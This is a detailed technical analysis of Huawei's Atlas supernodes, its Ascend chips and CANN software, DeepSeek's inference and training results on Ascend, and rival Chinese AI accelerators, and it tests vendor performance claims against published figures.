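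Optical links also fail more often than copper ones, and a large supernode has tens of thousands of them. Huawei handles this by detecting a fault and switching to another optical path within roughly 100 nanoseconds. A lane carries only about 1,400 bytes in that time, so little data has to be resent and the program should keep running without interruption. Xu claims that this and redesigned components make the optical links 100 times more reliable. Huawei has not published failure records that would let others check this claim.

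Liao and colleagues add a 65th accelerator to every rack as a spare. If one of the other 64 fails, the system sends its traffic through a switch to the spare, which adds one hop. They estimate that a network part in an 8,192-chip machine would fail about once every 98 hours, compared with once every 14 hours in a fully switched one. As an example of how much failures matter at this scale, 陶 cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, which stopped 419 times in 54 days.

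### A smaller Atlas 960

In September 2026 Huawei reduced the size of its next supernode by almost three quarters.

| | Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | Atlas 960E, as announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 15,488 | 4,096 |
| Peak speed at FP8 (PFLOPS) | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory (TB) | 4,460 | about 1,000 |
| Launch | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 with air cooling, Q4 2027 with liquid cooling |

Some reports used the earlier chip count. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still gave 15,488 chips on the day of the announcement, but Huawei's own text in Caijing gives 4,096. The new machine matches the peak speed of a full Atlas 950 with half as many chips.

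Huawei did not explain the reduction in its announcement. Memory may be one reason. If each chip has eight HBM stacks, as its planned specifications suggest, the original machine would have needed about 124,000 stacks and the new one would need about 33,000. Supernode size may also matter less now that Huawei plans to join supernodes with the same protocol it uses inside them.

The 960E's main novelty is its optical links. Ordinary optical modules plug into the edge of a server, so the electrical signal crosses a long stretch of circuit board to reach them, and most modules contain a chip that uses a lot of power to restore it. Huawei's near-packaged module, Hi-ONE, sits about 5 cm from the processor, so the signal degrades much less. Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 terabits per second and includes its own light source.

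According to Caijing, 5,500 of these modules replace 48,000 ordinary 800-gigabit-per-second modules. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000, but Caijing's number is more likely to be right because it better matches the total capacity. The 5,500 modules carry about 39,600 terabits per second, compared with 38,400 for 48,000 ordinary modules and 32,000 for 40,000 of them.

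Huawei puts the saving at more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator, which is more than a fifth of the Atlas 350 card's 600-watt limit. The claim is plausible. At a typical 15 watts each, 48,000 ordinary modules need 720 kilowatts. The Hi-ONE modules would then have to run on 170 kilowatts in total, or 31 watts each, which is 4.3 picojoules per bit instead of 19. Huawei also expects the machine to run twice as long between faults and to be available 99.8 per cent of the time. These are forecasts, since the system was still in testing in September.

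### Peerium and the million-chip claim

At the same conference, Huawei (2026) introduced Peerium, an architecture that is supposed to make a million processors work as one computer. It combines the memory addressing and peer access of UnifiedBus with Nested BSP, a way of organising programs. BSP stands for bulk synchronous parallel, a model from around 1990 in which all processors compute for a while, exchange data, wait for the slowest, then start the next round. "Nested" presumably means that small groups of chips do this often and large groups do it rarely. That would suit a network like the Atlas 950's, where nearby chips have the most bandwidth between them.

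Huawei's claim that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm" is marketing. Parallel computers are decades old, and none can compute anything that Turing's theoretical machine could not.

The claim of "strong scaling" to a million processors means that a job of fixed size keeps getting faster as an operator adds chips, up to a million. This is very hard to achieve, because any part of the job that cannot run in parallel soon takes up most of the running time. If one millionth of the work must run on a single chip, a million chips are only about 500,000 times as fast as one.

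Huawei has not published a test anywhere near a million chips. The closest evidence is a simulation by Liao and colleagues, in which two large models kept at least 95 per cent of their speed per chip as the system grew from about 1,000 to 64,000 chips. Caijing describes a two-tier network for up to 512,000 accelerators and a more complex layout for a million. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture* presents the million-chip machine as a future possibility.

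The largest system Huawei reports building is a cluster of 256,000 Atlas 950 cards. Liao Heng gave two reasons for a size in this range. First, it suits models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, which six or seven Chinese laboratories are expected to aim for within two years. Second, around 200,000 chips is a fairly conservative load for the power supply at a single Chinese data-centre site.

### What Huawei has delivered

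| System | What Huawei has announced | What was in use or on display by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 chips, from March 2025 | More than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 chips, Q4 2026 | 1,024-chip machine on display; volume supply of the 950DT version still ahead in September |
| Atlas 950 cluster | More than 520,000 chips, Q4 2026 | 256,000-card cluster being installed and tested |
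| Atlas 960E | 4,096 chips, from Q3 2027 | In testing |
| Peerium | Up to a million chips | No machine of that size |

The CloudMatrix numbers are consistent over time. Huawei reported more than 300 systems in September 2025, more than 750 in July 2026 and more than 1,000 in September 2026. A thousand full systems contain 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, well below the 610,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. 董 attributes the 1,000 systems to the Ascend 950 instead, but this must be a mistake, because even at 1,024 chips each they would contain over a million 950s.

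Huawei's statements leave the status of the Atlas 950 unclear. The conference text in Caijing describes Ascend 950 supernodes as already in commercial use at scale. On the same day, Xu told journalists that the 950DT supernodes for training were still in testing and that volume supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both statements can be true if the machines in commercial use are smaller or contain the 950PR, which came out first but which Xu said was not yet available in large numbers.

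There is no public evidence that an 8,192-chip Atlas 950 exists. Huawei first publicly displayed a real machine at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, an event announced in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026). That machine had 1,024 chips. Despite its title, *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the machine planned for another conference in mid-October was no larger. Huawei may be assembling full-size supernodes for the 256,000-card cluster, but it has not reported one in operation.

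That cluster is probably far from complete. If it consists of 950DTs, it needs more of them than Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese memory in all of 2026, and that estimate already looks too high.

### Do supernodes keep more chips busy?

Huawei's main argument for supernodes is that they waste less time on communication. Caijing reports that Huawei's Markov laboratory simulated two clusters of 100,000 accelerators, one made up of supernodes with about 4,000 chips each and the other of ordinary eight-chip servers. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) was 2.75 times as high with supernodes, though the Chinese wording, taken literally, could mean that it rose by 2.75 times, to 3.75 times the level with ordinary servers.

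Another claim attributed to Huawei is that MFU rose from 20 to 35 per cent for clusters of this size, an increase by a factor of only 1.75. Huawei's conference text gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether the two claims describe the same comparison. They could differ in the model, the supernode size or the baseline software.

The smaller gain fits better with Huawei's own figure of more than 40 per cent of training time spent on communication in large clusters of ordinary servers. If supernodes eliminated a share c of the training time and changed nothing else, the speed would rise by a factor of

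gain = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If communication takes up 40 per cent of the time, eliminating it gives a 1.67-fold gain. A 1.75-fold gain requires eliminating 43 per cent. For a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take up at least 64 per cent of the time and disappear completely. A cluster of 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers could spend that much time on communication, but it would be very inefficient.

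The baseline also limits how widely the result applies. Since MFU cannot exceed 100 per cent, the ordinary cluster's MFU must have been below 36 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia GPUs in eight-GPU servers, so a well-run cluster of that size could not gain as much. Huawei's simulation also omits a comparison with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which an operator choosing between the two companies' supernodes would need.

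## Measured performance on large models

In Huawei's most detailed test of a real model, on CloudMatrix 384, an Ascend 910C ran DeepSeek-R1 about 10 per cent slower than an Nvidia H100. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes R1, says the newer Ascend 950DT reaches 33 to 42 per cent of the throughput of a rival chip, probably Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek reportedly gave up an attempt to train a model on them in 2025.

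### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

Engineers from Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow ran R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the machine's 384 chips. They used INT8, an 8-bit integer format, because the 910C has no FP8 arithmetic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes how they divided the work:

1. A new prompt goes to one of 96 chips reserved for prefill.
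2. The prefill chip checks whether the shared memory pool already holds the key-value cache for the beginning of the prompt. It loads what it finds and computes the rest.
3. The prefill chip sends the finished cache to the decode chips, of which there are 160, and they write the answer.

The pool spans the 32 servers that hold these chips. An operator can enlarge each of the three parts separately, for example by adding prefill chips when users send longer prompts.

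The table shows tokens per second for each chip, and the same figures divided by the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Prompts were about 4,000 tokens long, and the limit for decode was 50 milliseconds per token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* takes the Nvidia figures from results published by others.

| System | Prefill (tokens/s) | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode (tokens/s) | Decode per TFLOPS |
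|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100 with the SGLang software | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

Huawei's headline prefill figure is higher, at 6,688 tokens per second, but it is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. The equivalent projection for the H100 is 7,417, so the 910C is still 10 per cent slower. Without the projection, the 910C is also slightly behind DeepSeek's test profile in prefill per TFLOPS, although the work in that test may have been unusually well balanced.

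R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations, excluding attention. At 5,655 tokens per second, the 910C therefore did about 418 trillion useful operations per second, or 28 per cent of its INT8 peak. The H100 reached about 24 per cent of its FP8 peak. In decode, the 910C reached about 10 per cent of its peak and the H100 about 8 per cent.

Dividing throughput by peak arithmetic overstates the 910C's relative performance in decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth. The 910C has 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth and the H100 has 3.35 TB/s. Per TB/s, the 910C produced about 6 per cent fewer tokens than the H100. But the H100 took 55.6 milliseconds per token, which would have exceeded the 50-millisecond limit, and it served 128 requests at once, compared with 96 on the 910C. Larger batches raise throughput, so the two chips may be closer in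 performance than the table's figures.

Both decode results also depend on the engineers' assumption that 70 per cent of the model's draft tokens were right. The model drafts one extra token at each step and checks it in the next, so at that rate each step produces 1.7 tokens on average. With 96 requests per chip, checking the drafts made each layer take 44 per cent longer, so the net gain was about 18 per cent. If only half the drafts were right, the gain would shrink to 4 per cent.

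Tighter limits on the time per token greatly reduced throughput. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, each chip could serve only 24 requests at once and produced 974 tokens per second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it served eight requests and produced 538 tokens per second.

The tests also suggest that the supernode's fast network helps. Engineers often split a batch in two so that chips can compute on one half while exchanging data for the other. This raised decode throughput by only 6 to 9 per cent on CloudMatrix, compared with a reported 35 per cent on H100 clusters, because the CloudMatrix chips already spent less time waiting for the network. When 90 per cent of a prompt was already in the memory pool, prefill throughput rose to 2.28 times the level without caching. Reading the cache over the supernode's network was up to 1.52 times as fast overall as reading it over the ordinary data-centre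 network.

Converting R1 to INT8 did little harm to its benchmark scores. The engineers compared the INT8 version with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks, and no score was more than 0.75 points lower.

Huawei stood to benefit from these results, and its engineers did not run the Nvidia chips. But they did publish the raw speeds, which favour Nvidia, along with the ratios that favour Huawei. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked a newer DeepSeek model on Nvidia's B200. Better software alone raised output from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in six weeks.

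### DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). With the code, it published performance figures from two hours of traffic on its live service that day, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026).

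The speeds and revenue in the table come from 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) and 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). The first three percentages also come from the second source.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Share of the rival chip's result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill per card | 26,030 tokens/s | 33% |
| Decode per card | – | 42% |
| Output for one user at low load | 332 tokens/s | 94% |
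| Revenue per card per hour | 117.9 yuan | 37% |

DeepSeek did not name the rival. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that it is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists only Blackwell GPUs and the Ascend 950 as supported hardware. If so, the 950DT has a little over a fifth of the rival's peak FP8 performance and half its memory bandwidth. Compared with the rival, it then does better in prefill than the difference in peak FP8 performance would suggest, and slightly worse in decode than the difference in bandwidth would suggest.

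The 94 per cent figure is much less informative about capacity. With few users, fixed delays such as starting each operation and waiting for the network take up much of the time, and a faster chip barely shortens them. Under DeepSeek's normal service load, each 950DT user received about 138 tokens per second.

DeepSeek also reported that half of all users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, although prompts averaged 98,440 tokens. The wait was short because 97.2 per cent of the input was already in the cache, which left only about 2,760 new tokens per request. Without the cache, an average prompt would have taken a single card about 3.8 seconds at its full-load speed.

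The revenue figure depends on DeepSeek's prices, but it conveniently combines prefill and decode into one comparison. An earlier report, *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, gives $38 per card per hour for a cluster of unspecified chips. That is more than twice the Ascend figure, so the cluster probably ran mainly on Nvidia hardware.

DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and would benefit if Ascend succeeded, but it still published figures that show the 950DT well behind. Anyone with the same hardware can now run the code.

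Its results for single operations look better for Huawei. FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library for the attention step, reaches 425 TFLOPS in prefill and 372 in decode on the Ascend 950, compared with 1,350 and 1,024 on the B200. 赵 puts the Ascend figures at 98.5 and 86.1 per cent of the chip's peak. Both percentages imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, which matches the 16-bit peak of the Cube units in a 950 with 32 working cores. If the B200 figures are also for 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's chip reaches only about 60 and 46 per cent of its peak. A well-written program can evidently keep the Ascend's arithmetic units busy during one operation. Keeping them busy for a whole model is harder, because the model has many kinds of operation and the chip must also wait for memory and other chips.

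### What CANN does

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is the software between an AI model and the chip. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that describes a model as a series of operations. For each operation, CANN supplies a kernel, a small program tuned for the chip. Its compiler combines the operations into an efficient sequence, and a library handles communication between chips.

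If CANN has no tuned kernel for an operation or a particular matrix size, the software uses a slower general method. The Cube units may then sit idle while the vector units or the CPU do the work. New model designs often need new kernels, so a chip that runs last year's models quickly can be slow on newer ones.

Software can greatly affect an accelerator's measured performance. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. Shan and colleagues report that AMD raised throughput on the same hardware more than a hundredfold in under a month, almost entirely by replacing general methods with proper kernels.

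Shan and colleagues found that only Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA had working, optimised support for DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, whereas only CUDA had supported V3 and R1 at launch. DeepSeek designed parts of V4 with Ascend in mind and has run some of its official service on Huawei chips since the first day. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned throughput would remain limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship 950PR supernodes in quantity.

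Shan and colleagues also studied a recording of V4 Flash running on 16 950DTs. Some of the computation ran entirely during other work, so it added no time. CANN also used kernels that combine arithmetic with communication, so the chip can start one before finishing the other. The recording shows careful optimisation but includes no direct comparison with Nvidia.

### How open and mature the software is

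Huawei began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025, which lets outside developers fix bugs and write kernels without waiting for Huawei. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six programming tools. One was TileLang, an open-source kernel-writing language that DeepSeek had adopted from another project. DeepSeek developed the other five, including DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts. By late November, DeepEP had reached 90 to 95 per cent of the network's physical limit on 8 to 32 cards. In the 2025 CloudMatrix test, Huawei's software reached 27 to 52 per cent on 256 Ascend dies. The chips and group sizes differ, but the software has probably improved a lot.

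Experts disagree on how mature Huawei's CANN software is. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls it "already mature and well developed". Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. The two views partly reflect different users. DeepSeek gets direct help from Huawei and has engineers who can write their own kernels, while most customers have neither.

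In a field study titled *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) found many problems running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 GB of memory. The 8-bit version graded other models' answers, and the 16-bit version could read images. Yu used vLLM-Ascend, an adaptation of the popular open-source program vLLM, and had to make 12 changes to its code before both versions worked.

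Some faults crashed the program, but others were harder to notice. In one case, the software merged several streams of data while passing them between groups of chips, which corrupted the model's output without any error message. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported invalid memory addresses and stopped, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

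Throughput for the 8-bit model peaked at about four streams of requests and fell when Yu added more. At six streams, each ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed, and dozens of requests were waiting. The number of streams is not directly comparable with the 96 requests per chip on CloudMatrix, because each of Yu's streams evidently contained many requests. Still, the software was clearly far from using the chips fully.

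Yu had no GPU for comparison, deliberately chose difficult models, and tested only one server and one software generation. Later versions may have fixed some of the faults. Both models eventually gave correct results, and Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that the engineering time costs more than the hardware itself. Ready-made instructions should reduce that cost. For example, SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, now documents a setup for V4 Flash on 16 Ascend cards at 50 milliseconds per token.

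Independent measurements of the 950 are still limited. Shan and Patel timed memory reads on a 950PR with 28 Cube cores. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 jobs running and 182 with 56. At 64 jobs it jumped to 391, because the chip has 56 vector cores and had to run the extra jobs in a second round. The cores also fell into two groups by read time, one for each die, so the boundary between the dies affects memory delays.

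### How Huawei trained its Pangu models

Training demands more of the software than inference does, because thousands of chips have to compute gradients as well as outputs, stay synchronized, and run for weeks or months. Huawei's best evidence that Ascend chips can do this is Pangu, its own family of language models.

In 2025 Huawei reported that it had pretrained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so every token uses all its parameters, and pretraining it took about three times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The run's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was above 50 per cent.

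One large gain came from keeping the pipeline full. Huawei divided the layers among eight groups of chips, and each batch of text had to pass through all eight. At the start, the later groups had nothing to do until the first results reached them, and at the end the earlier groups ran out of work. The share of time lost is

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1)

where p is the number of groups, m is the number of small batches that pass through, and v is the number of separate pieces of the model in each group. With eight groups, 16 batches and one piece each, the chips are idle for 30 per cent of the time. Huawei gave each group six smaller pieces, so work reached every group sooner and the idle share fell to 7 per cent. This change alone makes training about a third faster, if the additional communication costs nothing.

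Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because tokens must move between chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. On about 6,000 chips, Huawei reached an MFU of 30.0 per cent and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. Before tuning, it had reached 18.9 per cent and 610,000 tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. Throughput per chip therefore rose by about 60 per cent.

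Huawei made several changes to achieve this:

- It scheduled the traffic between experts to overlap with computation.
- It saved memory by discarding selected intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.
- It moved other results temporarily to the CPUs' memory.
- It chose the model's dimensions to suit the hardware.

The last change matters because Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and network bandwidth. Larger matrices need more operations for every number the chip loads, so they use more of that capacity. Huawei simulated different model designs before choosing one with suitable dimensions.

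The same tuning raised MFU to 35 per cent above its starting level on a smaller model described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). Huawei also divided that model's experts into groups and made every token use the same number from each group, so that chips holding different groups receive equal work.

These results are good for Ascend, but Huawei could adapt the model to the chip and consult the chip's designers. An outside laboratory with a finished model design would probably start at a lower MFU. The reported MFU also depends on how it is calculated. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which tests a training system on the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, assumes a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per processor, while Xue and colleagues list 379 for a 910C die. The lower peak makes the calculated MFU 7 per cent higher for the same run. Counting the attention calculations between each word and later words, which language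 models skip, would also raise the figure.

Pangu Ultra MoE trained at about 240 tokens per second on each Huawei chip. DeepSeek pretrained V3, which has a similar number of active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. The H800 was therefore more than six times as fast. Its peak 16-bit throughput is nearly three times that of Huawei's chip, and DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the work, which can double the speed again. Hardware and number formats explain most of the difference, so Huawei's software may not have been much less efficient.

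### DeepSeek's failed run and what came after

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times had reported the episode in August 2025, citing unnamed sources who described unstable chips, slow connections between them and weak software. Neither company has published a technical explanation, so it is unclear which of these problems was decisive. DeepSeek may have been training an existing model further rather than pretraining a new one, since it made R1 from V3 that way.

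Since then, the largest publicly reported training run of a DeepSeek model on Ascend has been post-training, which improves a model after it has learned from its main body of text. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of the V4 family on an Ascend supernode, which can change all the model's weights, whereas methods that need less computation adjust only a small added part.

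Training all the weights typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 26 TB for this model. A thousand 910Cs have 128 TB, so the model fits comfortably. The post-training run shows that Ascend can calculate and apply gradients for a very large model. But it is a much easier test of reliability than pretraining, because post-training usually involves far less text and 1,000 chips fail less often than 10,000. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers do well in inference but still struggle with training.

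Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend servers. This was training from scratch, but image generators are usually much smaller than the largest language models. Huawei's Pangu runs from 2025 remain the best-documented examples of full pretraining at large scale.

| Model | Work done on Ascend | Chips | Result | Who reported it |
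|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters | Pretraining | 8,192 | Completed, MFU above 50% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Pretraining | About 6,000 | Completed, MFU 30% | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training, stage unclear | Not known | Abandoned | Financial Times |
| DeepSeek V4, 1.6 trillion | Post-training | 1,000 | Completed | Shenzhen government |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inference only | Not known | In commercial use | DeepSeek |

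DeepSeek reportedly plans to try training on Ascend chips again with its next main model, V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a report in STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip, whereas 赵 refers to the next Ascend generation. If DeepSeek uses the 950DT, it can start with software it already runs every day. The 960DT would more than double the memory bandwidth, but it is a new chip whose memory supply is still uncertain.

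## How other Chinese designers use the same nodes

Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have domestic choices besides Ascend. About 15 Chinese designers compete for SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, and in June 2026 Deng expected Huawei and Cambricon to lead the market for AI server chips (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Cambricon's revenue doubled to 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. According to *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026), its growth now depends mainly on supply.

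Other Chinese designers use most of Huawei's methods on a smaller scale. The biggest differences are GPU designs that make it easier to reuse Nvidia software and a plan to bond memory directly onto logic made on an older 14 nm process.

### Seven alternatives to Ascend

The table compares one chip from each of seven designers with the Ascend 950DT. Most figures are the companies' own ratings. Several companies have newer chips with fewer published details. A dash means there is no figure reliable enough to list.

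| Designer | Chip | Foundry and node | Memory | Peak speed (TFLOPS) | Largest linked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | SMIC, 7 nm class | – | – | – |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu 810E | – | 96 GB HBM2E | – | 128 chips |
| Baidu | Kunlun P800 | 7 nm class, foundry unconfirmed | – | 345 at FP16 (press reports) | 256 chips, 512 planned for late 2026 |
| Hygon | K100 AI | – | 64 GB | – | 640 cards, in a system from Sugon |
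| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | – | 80 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 at FP8 | 256 chips (announced) |
| MetaX | C500 | 7 nm class, foundry unconfirmed | 64 GB HBM2E | 240 at FP16 | – |
| Biren | BR166 | 7 nm class, foundry unconfirmed | – | – | 1,024 cards planned |
| Huawei | Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 (likely) | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | 547 at FP16, 1,034 at FP8 | 1,024 chips on display, 8,192 planned |

On paper, the Moore Threads chip nearly matches the 950DT in FP8 arithmetic but has only 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth. It must perform about 625 operations per byte it reads to reach its peak speed, close to the ratio for Huawei's 950PR. It should therefore do much better in prefill than in decode.

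Memory capacity also differs a lot. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 GB at 8 bits, so it fits in a server with eight 950DTs (1,152 GB) or eight Zhenwu 810Es (768 GB). Eight MTT S5000s have 640 GB and eight C500s have 512 GB, so operators have to spread the model over more than one server or convert it to a format with fewer bits.

### GPU designs that make software easier to move

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, described two families of AI chip in a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. He classed Ascend and Google's TPU as chips designed for one field, and Nvidia's H100 and the chips of the Chinese company Iluvatar as general-purpose GPUs. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Hygon also build GPUs.

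Outside Google, developers wrote most AI software for GPUs, in Nvidia's CUDA. A company with a similar GPU can move much of that software in four steps:

1. A conversion tool replaces the names of Nvidia's functions with those of the company's own. Moore Threads calls its tool MUSIFY.
2. The company's compiler translates the program into instructions for its chip.
3. The company's own libraries take the place of Nvidia's closed ones for matrix multiplication and communication.
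4. Engineers find the parts that run slowly and rewrite them.

The fourth step is the hardest because a well-tuned CUDA kernel depends on the size of Nvidia's buffers and on how many threads run in lockstep, and the fastest kernels use instructions that exist only on recent Nvidia chips. Converted software may therefore work on the first day but run slowly. Ascend programmers usually have more to do, because they must divide the work into tiles and plan every transfer between buffers.

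The GPU approach needs more chip area for the same arithmetic. In Huawei's 2019 measurements, a DaVinci core did 1.9 times as much FP16 arithmetic per square millimetre as a GPU core of that time. The gap is probably smaller now, since GPUs have larger matrix units, but they still use more of their area for scheduling threads. The extra area matters more on SMIC's processes than on TSMC's. A start-up may still be better off with the GPU approach, because it cannot afford the thousands of engineers that Huawei can put on CANN.

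Another problem is that each of the many GPU makers has its own tools. Gao Linli of Moore Threads says in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that adapting to every vendor's toolchain is too much of a burden for developers, and that the industry wants one set of code to run on all domestic hardware. Huawei has made the 950 somewhat more like a GPU by adding SIMT threads.

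Published tests of these chips are rare. In October 2026, Iluvatar ran its new Tiangai 300 beside an Nvidia H200 at an open day for journalists. 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* reports that the Tiangai 300 reached the H200's level in the scenarios shown. Iluvatar chose those scenarios, so the result doesn't show how the chip compares on other workloads.

### Older memory and multi-die packages

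Several of these designers use HBM2E, which made up most of the stacks Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls. Newer designs use HBM3 or HBM3E, so their designers compete with Huawei for CXMT's output and for smuggled stacks.

Cambricon used ordinary low-power memory well before Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses it too. Cambricon's Siyuan 370, from 2021, uses LPDDR5, and a card with one of these chips has 24 GB of memory and about 307 GB/s of bandwidth. Cambricon could still buy HBM at the time, so it presumably chose LPDDR5 because it was cheaper. The 950PR makes a similar trade-off, with about five times the bandwidth.

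The Siyuan 370 also has two compute dies in one package. Biren's BR100 took the same approach in 2022 with two large dies, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. Their combined area was 1,074 mm², too large to print as a single die. Biren rated the link between the dies at 896 GB/s, compared with 540 GB/s in Huawei's later 910C.

TSMC reportedly stopped making Biren's chip after the US rules of October 2022, and Biren had to find another way to supply its customers. Its BR166 combines two of the dies it sells individually as the BR106, just as Huawei's 910C combines two 910B dies. Using the same die in both products saves the cost of designing a second chip and lets the company decide late how many of each to assemble.

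### Supernodes from other companies

Supernodes dominated the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite*, describes them as China's answer to US limits on advanced chips. Cao (2026), in *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks*, reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts saw competition moving from single-chip specifications to "interconnects, memory sharing, and system reliability".

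Most of the other machines are much smaller than Huawei's. Ding Yunfan, a vice-president at Biren, said at the conference that one reason is copper links, which effectively limit current designs to 128 GPUs. Cao (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based ‘supernodes’ to match Nvidia*, reports that Biren hopes to reach 1,024 cards with near-packaged optics, which Huawei's Hi-ONE modules also use. Sugon's 640-card system exceeds Ding's limit, so 128 is more of a practical limit for certain layouts than a physical one.

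A smaller supernode can still match Nvidia's rack in theoretical peak performance. Baidu's planned system of 512 Kunlun P800s would reach about 177 PFLOPS at FP16, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The 256-chip system from Moore Threads would reach 256 PFLOPS at FP8, compared with about 360 for the rack. These totals don't account for the performance lost by splitting the work over four to seven times as many chips.

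Lenovo says its supernode improves efficiency by more than 30 per cent over ordinary servers. China Daily gives no workload or baseline for the claim. If the whole gain came from eliminating communication, communication would have to take up 23 per cent of the total time, which is believable for a medium-sized cluster. Huawei's claims of 1.75 and 2.75 times are for clusters of about 100,000 chips, where communication takes longer.

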